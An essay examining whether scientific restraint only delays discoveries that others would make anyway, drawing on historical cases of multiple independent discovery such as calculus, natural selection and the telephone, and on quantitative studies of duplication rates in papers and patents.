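# Multiple independent discovery and whether scientific restraint only delays the inevitable

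## The claim that restraint only postpones a discovery

Multiple independent discovery occurs when two or more people or groups, working separately, make the same discovery or invention. The telephone is a common example. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell and, some hours later, a preliminary notice from Elisha Gray. According to the historian David Hounshell's *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1980), both described how to send speech down a wire by varying the resistance in an electrical circuit. The usual inference is that if Bell had fallen ill that winter, somebody else would have introduced much the same device at about the same time.

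People draw the same inference about research they fear. Geoffrey Hinton, whose ideas underlie much of today's artificial intelligence, told the New York Times in 2023 that he regretted his life's work because of how others might misuse it. He added, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have," and called this "the normal excuse" (Fortune, 2023). If the excuse is sound, a scientist who declines to do dangerous work changes little except who makes the discovery and perhaps when.

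AI systems that do research make the question pressing. Their owners can run thousands of copies on one problem, so a finding that one careful group withholds has many more chances to be discovered elsewhere. The argument also applies to the companies that build these systems, since a company that pauses may only be leaving the next step to a rival.

### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs like this:

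1. Every discovery has preconditions, and nobody can make it before they are in place.
2. Once they are in place, several people or groups can make the discovery, and if one does not, another will.
3. Those who hold back therefore only postpone it.
4. The postponement is not worth its cost.

These steps are not equally strong. Step 1 is close to a truism, since nobody could have invented the telephone before the battery. Step 2 assumes that a discovery that can be made will be made, but a discovery may be within reach of a hundred people, none of whom happens to look. The word "only" in step 3 is a problem because it covers both a postponement of a week and one of a century. Step 4 is a judgement about advantages and disadvantages, and would need its own argument even if the other three steps were certain.

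A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently, and a *singleton* is one that only one person or group makes. *Preconditions* are the knowledge, tools, materials and demand needed to make a given discovery. A *hazardous discovery* is one that gives those who know it a new means of doing large-scale harm. *Restraint* is a choice, by one group or by many together, not to pursue, publish or release a line of work.

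The two quantities that matter most are the rediscovery rate and the delay. The *rediscovery rate* is the chance per year that someone else independently makes a discovery that one group has withheld or chosen not to pursue. The *delay* is how much later a discovery arrives or spreads because of restraint. The higher the rate, the shorter the delay. If the chance is one in two each year, the wait for a rediscovery averages two years, and if it is one in a hundred, the wait averages a century. A believer in step 3 can accept either figure, since the discovery eventually arrives in both cases, but someone deciding whether to hold back needs to know which figure applies.

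### Where the idea came from

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued in *The Superorganic* (1917) that the discoveries of an age do not depend on who happens to be alive. He cited the telephone filings, the separate discoveries of oxygen by Priestley and Scheele, and the two expeditions that reached the South Pole in the same summer. If Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both died before publishing on natural selection, he thought, others close behind would have done their work "immediately, as history reckons time". He wrote that Mendel's laws of heredity, which three scientists rediscovered within weeks of one another in 1900, "infallibly must have been discovered then".

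Mendel had presented his laws to a local scientific society in 1865 and published them the following year. Kroeber knew this but dated the discovery to the year when biologists were ready to use it. That may be a reasonable way to write the history of biology, but it is a poor guide to hazardous discoveries, because anyone who later finds a weapon recipe in an unread journal could use it.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked in an article whether inventions are inevitable, and supported their answer with a list of 148 cases. According to AcaWiki's short summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions do not depend on any single inventor and are inevitable if the preconditions are in place.

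Robert Merton, also a sociologist, went further in 1961. The blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including singletons. This is worth taking seriously because publication usually stops everyone else from looking, so a discovery with one name on it may be one that others would have made a little later. But the same reasoning makes the hypothesis hard to test, since a duplicate counts in its favour but the absence of one does not count against it.

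Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that the idea had itself been discovered independently several times. Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all come upon it, and Francis Bacon had set down its main elements about 350 years before Merton's paper. Merton complained that none of these rediscoveries had developed the idea further. In particular, nobody had worked out what "inevitable" meant.

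### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Calling a discovery inevitable can mean that someone will find it eventually, provided people keep looking. It can also mean that someone will find it soon, within a few years of the preconditions being met, or that whoever finds it will find it in the same form and put it to the same use. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others, and the case against restraint usually requires more than the first.

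The history of the wheel supports the claim that a discovery will be made eventually, but casts doubt on the claim that it will be made soon. Princeton University Art Museum's *Wheeled feline*, a small figure of a young cat on wheels from Veracruz, Mexico, dates from between 600 and 900. Figures of this kind are the only evidence that anybody in Mesoamerica used wheels. They show that people there found the wheel with no Old World cart to copy. The Princeton cat is some four thousand years younger than the oldest Old World wheels, although a fair count of the delay would start when Mesoamerica had the preconditions for the wheel, and nobody knows that date.

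Independent discoveries are not always put to the same use. *Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica* (Diehl and Mandeville, 1987) describes wheeled animal figures as the "sole, small context" in which wheels were commonplace in the Americas before Columbus. According to the magazine Cabinet, scholars now think the figures served mainly in ritual, partly because people buried them with care in offerings connected with the building of mounds. People had stopped making them by the time the Spanish arrived.

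The usual explanations for why nobody built a cart are the lack of draft animals and the rugged landscape. Neither fully explains it, since a wheelbarrow needs no ox and parts of the region are flat. A defender of inevitability can still reply that draft animals were a precondition of the cart, so it was not due yet. That may be right, but if whatever was missing when a discovery failed to appear counts afterwards as a precondition, no case could ever be evidence against inevitability. Testing the claim requires naming the preconditions before looking at the outcome, which historians can seldom do.

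Some people who believe discoveries are inevitable accept that their form is not. Kevin Kelly argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) that if one inventor does not produce a thing then another will, and that the incandescent light bulb was bound to come, though not necessarily with a coiled filament of carbonised bamboo. He adds that such particulars often matter more to us than the inevitable part. They mattered for the telephone, which Gray thought commercially worthless and dropped. They can matter even more for a hazardous discovery, because the same physics may be used in a power station or a bomb.

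Most practical disputes about restraint are about how soon a discovery would be made anyway, and here the early writers support the case against restraint less than their reputation suggests. Kroeber used "immediately" on a historian's timescale. By his own account, Darwin had the idea of natural selection for twenty years and published only when Wallace arrived at it too. Two decades, though negligible in the history of civilisation, is a long time for anyone trying to prepare a defence against a new weapon or disease.

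Merton was more careful. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had yet properly identified, because historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. The chance of a solution within a given period depends on that number. He warned that if research funders tried to save money by paying only one team to work on each problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He meant this as a reason to pay for some duplication, but it is also a reason to expect restraint to work for a while, because discoveries are less likely to come soon when people leave a field.

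### Four kinds of restraint

How long restraint delays a discovery depends on what the cautious party holds back. The simplest kind of restraint is not doing the research. This removes one searcher, leaves the others where they were, and produces no results that could leak. The delay is the lead that the group that stopped had over the next one, which may be hours if the two were nearly level or decades if the first was far ahead.

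Not publishing a finding is different from never making it, because somebody already knows it. Many of the chemist Henry Cavendish's results remained unknown after his death, and later scientists rediscovered them, a case that *Classics in Historiography of Science* takes from Merton. An unpublished finding can also get out through theft or loose talk, which can make the delay shorter than the rediscovery rate alone would suggest.

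A company can also build a product, announce it, and decide not to release it. This keeps the product from people who could not build it themselves, but it does much less to slow those who could, because they now know that it is possible and roughly where to start. Withholding a product is therefore very different from withholding an idea, even if the people responsible call both caution.

The last kind is a *moratorium* that a whole field observes. In this case, the "somebody else" in Hinton's excuse has also agreed to stop, so the inference from step 2 to step 3 is much weaker. Even if many people could make a discovery, it doesn't follow that one of them will if they all hold back. Somebody might still cheat, or somebody outside the agreement might catch up. The chance of this varies by field, depending on the cost of the equipment, how easy compliance is to check, and how many people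 know enough to try.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses "restraint" more narrowly, for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development or at least from deployment, and treats delay as a separate, milder strategy. Step 3 implies that indefinite restraint will turn out to have been delay, whatever people intend. Maas doubts this. He lists many technologies that people at the time expected but nobody built, or that somebody began and then abandoned. He also reports the worry that gives step 4 much of its appeal, that a developer who holds back merely leaves the technology to less scrupulous developers. On that view, restraint not only loses time but also changes who gets there first.

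### What evidence could bear on each step

Lists of simultaneous discoveries support step 2 less than people suppose. Their compilers want to show that science has some redundancy, so that relativity would have arrived even if Einstein had died in childhood. The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of anecdotes shows only that several people can have the same idea. Finding out how often this happens requires systematic counts, which take a whole body of research and measure how much of it more than one group produced. Such counts can replace the "will" in step 2 with a proportion.

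The share of discoveries that are multiples does not by itself show how long a rediscovery would take, but probability models can use it to estimate a rediscovery rate and, from that, the delay that step 3 plays down. Research that governments kept secret, or that went on in countries cut off from each other, tests steps 2 and 3 more directly, because neither side could simply read the other's results. Historians can also often date both discoveries, compare their form, and see what each side did with them.

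Cases in which scientists deliberately held back bear most directly on step 3, because one can check whether someone else did the work and how many years later. The gaps between AI developers provide a similar measurement today. If a rival can match the leading company's system within months, the leader can delay such a system by only about that long by stopping alone, unless the rival was only following its example.

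None of this decides step 4. A two-year delay could be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what people do with the time and what they lose by waiting. A 2025 essay by the AI start-up Mechanize takes the argument to this last step, where a claim about the history of science becomes advice about what to do.

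## Historical lists of simultaneous discoveries

Most later writers on multiples have drawn on the list Ogburn and Thomas published in 1922. According to Kevin Kelly's chapter *Convergence* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. Their 148 entries start with astronomy and end with practical inventions such as the balloon and the typewriter. Each entry is a line or two long, with a short title followed by names and dates. Most have two or three names, though the telescope entry has nine.

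The entries include three astronomers who first measured the distance to a star in 1838 and two Frenchmen who each worked out colour photography in 1869. At least forty entries give the same year for two or more people. Ogburn and Thomas found six men who claimed to have put electric motors on a railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

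Some of the discoveries on Ogburn and Thomas's list were hardly simultaneous. They paired Lobachevsky's work on parallel lines, from 1840, with Saccheri's from 1733, and credited one method of calculating logarithms to five people, the earliest in 1624 and the last in 1806. They remarked that most of the widely separated dates had special explanations, which may be so. These entries are still some of the most useful for estimating how long a discovery might stay unmade if its first discoverer kept quiet, and they suggest a range from weeks to more than a century.

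### Merton's case that singletons are the exception

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber worked on a larger collection. Merton wrote in 1963 that they had examined 264 cases, though some later accounts give the number as 261. They found that the discoverers disputed who came first in 92% of the multiples from before 1700, roughly three-quarters of those from the eighteenth century and the first half of the nineteenth, and only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth. Merton thought scientists might be learning to expect that others would make the same discoveries. The decline in disputes probably also makes recent multiples harder to find, because fewer of them leave behind the letters and pamphlets that a public quarrel produces.

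Two years earlier, in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) had treated multiple discovery as normal, whereas others wondered why some discoveries happen twice. He thought singletons, discoveries made only once, were "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

His main reason was that most duplicates never reach the record. Scientists often drop a problem when they see that somebody else is ahead. *Convergence* gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who started on a set of questions, noticed several authors following the same line, and turned to something else. Other scientists finish the work but don't publish it. Historians know from the notebooks of Cavendish and Gauss that both men did this, but nobody reads the notebooks of minor chemists as carefully. Once a result is in print,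 people treat anyone who reaches it later as having confirmed it, even if that person had never heard of the original.

These are good reasons to think that the lists are too short, but weaker reasons to think that every singleton is really a multiple. Hadamard's note shows that other people were working on his questions, but not that they would have answered them, or when. The legal scholar Mark Lemley believes that multiples are the overwhelming norm, yet he allows in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) that true singletons exist and says that they often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. If so, a hazardous discovery that somebody made by accident might have a much lower rediscovery rate than one that several laboratories were trying to make.

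Merton also replied to people who pointed to Newton or Kelvin. He agreed that great scientists were unusual, but thought this was because they took part in so many multiples. If a genius's discoveries had stayed unknown, he argued, others would eventually have made them, although it would have taken a considerable number of less gifted people. The delay therefore seems to depend on who holds back. A field can quickly replace a competent chemist, but if its best one holds back, it may have to wait for several people to make the same discoveries separately.

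### Calculus

Newton worked out the essentials of calculus in 1665 and 1666, showed manuscripts to a few people, and published no full account until 1704. Leibniz reached his own version in 1675 and published it in 1684. Ogburn and Thomas dated Newton's discovery to 1671 and Leibniz's to 1676, but the gap is about ten years if counted from Newton's first work.

Newton and Leibniz both built on a generation of mathematicians who had been finding areas, lengths and tangents for particular curves, and several of those results have their own entries on the list of 148. In 1676 Newton sent Leibniz two letters through the secretary of the Royal Society, and Leibniz saw some of Newton's papers in London that autumn. One of Newton's admirers hinted in 1699 that Leibniz had borrowed calculus from Newton, and the quarrel lasted for the rest of both men's lives. Historians now accept that Leibniz worked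 independently, largely because his notebooks show that he had the main ideas before he saw the papers. Their methods also looked different, since Newton imagined quantities flowing through time and Leibniz worked with infinitely small differences. *Convergence* notes that mathematicians took a while to reconcile the two.

Newton kept calculus largely to himself, which had the same effect as deliberate restraint would have had, although he wasn't trying to prevent harm. Mathematicians all over Europe wanted such a method and had most of the ingredients for it. Someone else found it nine or ten years after Newton did, and the public got it about eighteen years after his discovery.

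### Natural selection

Ogburn and Thomas gave 1858 as the date for both Darwin and Wallace, the year colleagues presented their papers together. But Darwin had thought of natural selection in 1838, after reading Thomas Malthus's essay on how populations outgrow their food supply. Wallace thought of it twenty years later, when he remembered the same essay during a fever in the Malay Archipelago.

Neither Darwin nor Wallace took the idea of natural selection from the other, but their sources overlapped a great deal. The historian John Hedley Brooke points out that both came from an island full of industrial competition, that each remembered Malthus at a critical moment, and that people were already discussing evolution, as the anonymous 1844 book *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* shows. *Convergence* agrees with Kroeber that others would have found natural selection without Darwin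 and Wallace, and cites other naturalists' notebooks as evidence. It adds that these others need not even have read Malthus.

At least two people had described natural selection before Darwin and Wallace. William Wells, a physician, used the principle to explain differences in human skin colour in a paper that he read to the Royal Society in 1813. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, stated it more generally in 1831, in the appendix to a book on growing timber for warships. Hardly anyone noticed, and Darwin learned of both men only after he had published *On the Origin of Species*. The idea was clearly within reach of more than one person, but biologists did almost nothing with it in the forty-five years between Wells's paper and the joint presentation of 1858.

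### The telephone

The telephone has the shortest gap of the three, and accounts differ on who filed first, though the order hardly matters for estimating a delay. In the usual version, Bell's application reached the Patent Office some hours before Gray's notice, but *Convergence* puts Gray three hours ahead of Bell. Lemley says only that they filed on the same day, and that the Supreme Court later filled a whole volume of its reports deciding whether Bell could patent something he had not yet got to work.

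Whether the two were independent matters more, and people at the time had doubts. Each side accused the other of spying and fraud. A more innocent explanation for at least part of the coincidence is that Bell and Gray had been working on the same commercial problem. Telegraph companies wanted to send several messages down one wire at once, and both men were trying to do this with tones of different pitch. Anyone who could send several tones was close to being able to send a voice.

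Others had built telephones before Bell and Gray. Philipp Reis, a German schoolteacher, built one in 1861 that carried tunes fairly well and speech badly. Antonio Meucci, an Italian living in New York, also had a voice device. *Convergence* says that he patented it in 1860, but he only filed a caveat, a preliminary notice like Gray's, in 1871, and he let it lapse in 1874 for lack of money. The gap between the first telephone and the second is about ten years if any device that sends sound down a wire counts, and a few hours if only Bell's and Gray's way of transmitting speech does.

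### Whether two people made the same discovery

The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Inventions and Economic Growth* (1966) that titles in these lists, such as "steamboat" or "telegraph", name whole classes of machines, and that the people listed beside a title often invented different members of the class. Ogburn and Thomas had partly acknowledged this difficulty when they complained that it was hard to reduce a discovery to a title short enough for a list. In 1978 the historian Edward Constant raised a similar problem about the steam turbine, for which several engineers developed markedly different designs in the 1880s and 1890s.

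Thomas Kuhn's 1959 essay on energy conservation is probably the best-known version of the objection for science. Ogburn and Thomas listed five discoverers of energy conservation between 1843 and 1847. Kuhn counted twelve people who had grasped some important part of the idea between 1830 and 1850, but found that hardly any two had said the same thing. Some were interested in engines and others in batteries, and one had started from the colour of sailors' blood in the tropics. Physicists only later saw these ideas as a single law. Kuhn still thought the cluster needed explaining, but the twelve had found parts of the law at nearly the same time, rather than the whole law.

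Kelly replies that the items match when described generally enough. Three historians of Edison's work counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before him, and *Convergence* treats their bulbs as attempts at one underlying design. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated different orbits for Neptune, but both pointed to the right patch of sky.

How broadly to define a discovery depends on the question. For a hazardous discovery, the relevant question is whether the second version would let people do the same thing as the first. Two different recipes for one poison count as the same discovery by this test, so Schmookler's objection is weaker here than in the history of technology. But the test can also be strict. A bulb that burns out in minutes can't light a house, so someone who held back the last improvement might delay electric lighting even with 23 bulbs in existence.

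In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin suggested a different test, which would credit people with a discovery only if it was part of their central message. Matthew, whose book was about ships' timber, would fail, and so would Wells. Patinkin was concerned with assigning credit fairly, but it also helps restraint that people can come upon an important idea, fail to see how important it is, and leave it in an appendix.

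### How independent the discoverers were

Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 includes the use of ether as an anaesthetic, for which they gave five names, four of them dated 1846. But Charles Jackson had advised William Morton to try ether, and the two London practitioners on the list, Robinson and Liston, used it in December 1846 because news had just arrived of Morton's demonstration in Boston. Only Crawford Long, who had operated with ether in Georgia in 1842 but had not published, was independent of Morton. That leaves two independent discoveries, four years apart, instead of five.

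Scientists can't always tell whether they made a discovery independently. Merton discusses *cryptomnesia*, in which people forget where they met an idea and take it for their own. The physiologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea for the experiment that later made him famous. Years afterwards, a former student told him that he had reported the basic idea in full eighteen years before. People who can forget their own ideas this thoroughly can certainly forget that an idea came from someone else.

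Merton also describes, though for a different purpose, how Sigmund Freud nearly discovered local anaesthesia. In 1884 Freud suspected that cocaine might numb the eye, but he broke off his work to visit his fiancée. By the time he returned, his friend Carl Koller had done the decisive experiment. Freud had talked to Koller about cocaine before he left, so this is not a clear case of somebody else independently making a discovery that one scientist had put off.

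Defenders of inevitability have a fair answer to the complaint about shared sources. They claim that discoveries come when the preconditions are in place, and that these preconditions include shared books and instruments. I think this answer works for Darwin and Wallace, who had both read Malthus, but not for Freud and Koller.

Malthus's essay was already in print, so Wallace could read it despite Darwin's silence. Koller became interested in cocaine partly through Freud, who might have delayed Koller's discovery by not mentioning the drug. When the shared source is the first discoverer, a multiple is evidence that information spreads, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if that person kept quiet.

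### Successes without a denominator

In *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book of the same name, the psychologist Floyd Allport objected that Ogburn had listed the discoveries that more than one person made but not those that only one person made. Without the second list, nobody can tell whether the 148 discoveries on the first are most of the important discoveries of five centuries or a tiny fraction of them. Allport also thought Ogburn had made inventions sound too automatic, since somebody with enough ability still has to think of them.

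Later writers have sometimes overlooked the first complaint. Lemley cites Ogburn and Thomas as finding that inventors rarely come up with an idea that no one else develops independently. Ogburn and Thomas's list can't show how rare such ideas are, because they collected only multiples. The reference entry *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports a related criticism, that the theory of multiples doesn't explain discoveries made only once.

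Lemley's own case histories are better evidence because he started with famously important inventions and then looked for rivals, instead of choosing cases because they were multiples. He found that others were experimenting along similar lines to James Watt, and he cites a history of the steamboat that discusses eight inventors, of whom Robert Fulton is the one people remember. His selection still leaves out unimportant inventions, and Clancy concludes that duplication is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big but much less common for the rest.

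Merton argued that many duplicate discoveries go unrecorded. This is the natural reply to Allport, because it implies that many discoveries that appear to have been made only once were made more than once. It is also a reason to distrust any percentage drawn from these lists, high or low.

### Discoveries that came late

Mendel needed pea plants, a garden, patience and some arithmetic. All of these had long been available when he presented his results in 1865, yet nobody else established the same laws and made them known in the next thirty-five years. Darwin crossed two forms of snapdragon and counted 88 plants of one form and 37 of the other in the second generation, not far from Mendel's ratio of three to one, but he did not see a law in it. Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900.

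Merton used cases like this to argue that duplicate discoveries are useful. A published finding can get lost among other publications, and each repeat improves its chance of being noticed. But Mendel's case also shows that the rate of rediscovery can change. For more than three decades the chance of rediscovery in any given year was evidently low, and around 1900 it became very high. A rate estimated in 1880 from the previous fifteen years would have been badly wrong for 1900, and vice versa.

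Anaesthesia has a similar history. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century. In 1800 Humphry Davy suggested in print that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons kept operating on conscious patients for another four decades.

Defenders of the theory usually reply that something else was missing. Biologists before 1900 knew too little about cells to see why Mendel's ratios mattered, and perhaps surgeons before 1840 did not think of pain as a problem they could solve. Merton's statement of the theory allows for this, since it includes the attention of enough investigators among the conditions for a discovery. This helps the case for restraint considerably, because a field that agrees to work on other problems removes one of those conditions.

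### What Lemley makes of the evidence

Lemley is interested in simultaneous invention because of its implications for American patent law. The law refuses patents for inventions that would be obvious to an ordinary practitioner, because patents are meant to bring the public inventions it would not otherwise get. If several teams usually reach an invention at about the same time, the public would have got most inventions anyway. Applied strictly, this theory would require the Patent Office, which granted 219,614 patents in 2010, to reject the vast majority of the most important applications. Lemley also reports that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers.

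He tentatively offers patent races as another justification. Inventors may work faster because they fear losing to a competitor who will then control the field. He admits that the historical support is uneven. If he is right, however, some of the discoveries on the lists were simultaneous because inventors were racing for a patent. Two teams can finish together because the necessary knowledge had become available, or because each was hurrying to beat the other. In the second case, the gap between them would be longer if there were nothing to win.

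*Convergence* cites the economist Adam Jaffe's figures on patent disputes, which fit either explanation. In 45% of the disputes he studied over near-simultaneous inventions, both parties could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70% within a year. Because these inventions were already known to be near-simultaneous, the figures can't show how long a second inventor usually takes to appear.

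Patents have also held inventions back, so they offer evidence of what happens when someone blocks a technology that others can build. According to Lemley, Glenn Curtiss and others soon made better aircraft than the Wright brothers, but the Wrights' lawsuits delayed those aircraft by more than a decade. Rivals trying to avoid Watt's steam engine patent, by contrast, went back to high-pressure steam, which engineers had thought was obsolete. Lemley credits one of their designs with making steam engines practical.

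## How often discoveries are duplicated

To answer Allport's objection to lists that contain only multiples, researchers have to choose a set of discoveries without checking whether they were duplicated, then count how many had a second discoverer. The set might be every US patent from a certain period, or every protein whose shape biologists have worked out. The resulting rate applies to that set and may be badly wrong for another.

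The count also depends on how similar two discoveries must be to qualify as duplicates, and how much time can separate them. Allowing a few months will give fewer duplicates than allowing a century. These choices matter so much that published figures range from about 0.02% to more than 50%.

### Scientific papers

The simplest method is to ask scientists. In *Competition in Science* (1974), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported that more than 60% of the American scientists he surveyed had at least one discovery that someone else published first. About a third worried that this would happen to their current work. Clancy puts the first figure at 63% and the sample at 1,947, while Hagstrom's abstract gives 1,718 as the number of people analyzed. The difference, perhaps due to some people leaving questions blank, is too small to matter here.

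The 63% covers a whole career, so it isn't the chance that any one discovery has a duplicate. A better guide to that is the 1.2% of respondents who said a rival had already beaten them on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average project was half finished, which makes the chance about 2.5% over a whole project. This is roughly compatible with the 63%, since a scientist who completes forty projects at that rate has a 64% chance of being beaten on at least one. But Hagstrom relied on scientists' own judgement of whether the other discovery was the same as theirs. He would also have missed people who had already dropped a project after being beaten and started another.

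The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, later found a way to count duplicates without asking anyone. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require biologists to deposit a structure there before publishing it. The archive keeps each deposit secret until publication, usually for two to six months, and releases it after a year if no paper appears. If a second team deposits the same protein during that time, neither team can have copied the other's deposit. The archive also includes the work of teams that lost the race and never published.

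In one of these races, a team in Leiden collected its X-ray data on a protein complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, did. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team and released it two months before. The Leiden team wrote that the rival structure was "essentially identical with ours".

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017. About 5% of projects were in a race, and a rival beat 2.9% of projects to release. The 2.9% is a project's chance of coming second, although Clancy describes it as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer. The 5% is more useful for thinking about restraint because it includes the winners, whose rivals already had the same structure ready and could have released it if the winners had kept quiet.

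Even the 5% is probably too low. Hill and Stein left out ties, including pairs of papers that a journal printed side by side. They also counted a race only if the losing team had finished its structure before the winner's came out. In a separate analysis, they found 1,778 teams that had collected their X-ray data but not finished when a rival released the structure, compared with 979 teams that had suitable records and lost under the stricter definition. If that ratio holds across the archive, rivals beat about 8% of projects rather than 3%. Including teams that gave up before depositing anything would raise the figure further.

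Protein structures may also be easier to duplicate than most research, because each has one right answer and nearly everyone uses the same method. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated findings before publication, so rivals had little chance to learn of each other's work and switch to different proteins.

The same survey asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance that somebody would beat them to publication. Their average answer was 27%, about three times the real figure of about 8% for comparable projects. Only 9% of the biologists who received the survey replied, and some may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap, but the gap is large. A scientist who says that somebody else would have done the work is making the same kind of estimate.

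Duplicate discoveries can also be counted using the wording or citations of papers. According to Clancy, Painter and colleagues (2020) collected the technical terms that appeared in articles on evolutionary medicine between 1991 and 2006, then found 3,488 new terms from the next five years that were used again in a later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. A new term in this field usually means that someone has borrowed a concept from another field, which is a modest discovery. Some of the pairs may also be two papers by one author, so Clancy thinks 2% or 3% is more realistic.

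Michaël Bikard (2020) searched for pairs of biomedical papers that later authors often cited together in the same brackets, reasoning that such papers report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs. Many appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, so his method includes the ties that Hill and Stein discarded, but it misses any race in which the winner received nearly all the citations.

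Bikard's pairs are useful for studying duplicated discoveries, but it is hard to calculate a rate from them. If all 29.3 million papers in the PubMed database could have qualified, fewer than one in a thousand had a twin. To qualify, though, a paper needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing both twins had to be available in full. Nobody seems to know how many papers meet these conditions. If a tenth do, at most about 0.7% of them have a twin, and if a hundredth do, up to about 7% could.

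### Patents

Patent records are an attractive source of evidence on duplicate inventions because patent offices have a legal reason to look for them. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the Patent Office could open a proceeding called an *interference* to decide who had invented it first.

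Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) gathered all 1,329 patent interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period to get a duplication rate of 0.02%. He counts every decision as a real duplicate, although the Patent Office ruled in 3.5% of them that the two inventions did not conflict. But the figure is far too low in other respects. For example, it omits inventors who heard that a competitor was ahead and never applied.

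Rejected patent applications offer another way to estimate duplication. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had used about 14% of them to reject a later application for lack of novelty. Many of those later applicants probably narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway. To estimate how many never got one, Clancy used a separate set of applications, of which 56% met a novelty objection at some stage and 32% never became patents. If lack of novelty caused all of those failures, 57% of the applications that met the objection failed because of it. Applying that rate to the 14% gives an estimate of about 8% of patents reinvented over a decade.

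Clancy calls this an upper bound but admits it could be wrong in either direction. It is too low if inventors search the records, find that someone has already had their idea, and stop. It is too high if many of the rejected applicants knew about the earlier patent and were trying to claim something slightly different.

In 2000 the Patent Office began publishing most applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues (2020) found that this reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5% to 15%. Most of the overlap therefore did not depend on secrecy. The applicants could have found the earlier invention but either didn't look or applied anyway, so the 8% is weak evidence of independent discovery.

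### Potter's survey of major inventions

All these figures are far below what the historical lists seem to imply. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, an essay on his website Construction Physics, Brian Potter (2025) tried to find out whether a proper count would still show the difference. He started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which includes inventions because they were important, whether or not they had several inventors. He kept the 190 or so from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each one.

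Potter accepted three kinds of parallel effort. The weakest was a description of the same idea with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld patented a device much like the transistor in 1926, about two decades before Bell Labs built one, and Potter counted him even though the materials of the 1920s would almost certainly not have allowed a working version. The next was a serious attempt to make the thing. Wilhelm Ostwald took the right approach to making ammonia, using high pressure and a metal catalyst, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. The strongest was a second success or near-success, such as the jet engines that Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s.

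Potter found some kind of parallel effort for 105 of the inventions, or about 55%. For 72 of them, about 38%, more than one effort succeeded or nearly succeeded. The rate changed little between 1800 and 1970, and it was similar for chemical, mechanical, electrical and medical inventions.

Potter says many of the classifications were judgement calls. He was unsure whether Gray's telephone was a serious attempt or only a description. Vasily Petrov discovered the electric arc before Humphry Davy but apparently never tried to make a lamp from it. Independence was even harder to judge. Potter excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's, and Peter Durand because he seems to have simply patented Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. But he did not exclude inventors just because they might have known of other attempts, and he generally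 believed historians who called two efforts independent.

The 72 cases are the better guide to whether restraint only delays a discovery. If Bell Labs had kept the transistor to itself, Lilienfeld's patent would not have given anyone a working one. Even the 72 include some near-successes, which may still have needed years of work.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because they allowed very different amounts of time for a second discoverer to appear.

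| Study | Discoveries counted | Time allowed for a second discoverer | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Scientists' current projects | The length of a project | About 2.5%, by Clancy's estimate |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures | A few months | About 5% in a race, 2.9% beaten |
| Painter and colleagues | New terms in evolutionary medicine | One calendar year | 5.6% before correction |
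| Bikard | Biomedical papers | No fixed limit, usually short | Unknown |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | US patent applications | While both parties were claiming the invention | 0.02% |
| Cotropia and Schwartz | US patents | About a decade | About 8%, by Clancy's estimate |
| Potter | Famous inventions, 1800–1970 | No limit | 38% with two successes or near-successes |

Samuel Morse began work on the telegraph in 1832, apparently without knowing that Francisco Salvá Campillo had proposed an electric telegraph in 1804. Potter cites this as an example of multiple invention. Hill and Stein would not have paired the two inventors, because their method only looks for duplicates until the first result comes out. A small chance of duplication each year can add up to a large one over several decades, so rates of a few per cent and 38% need not contradict each other.

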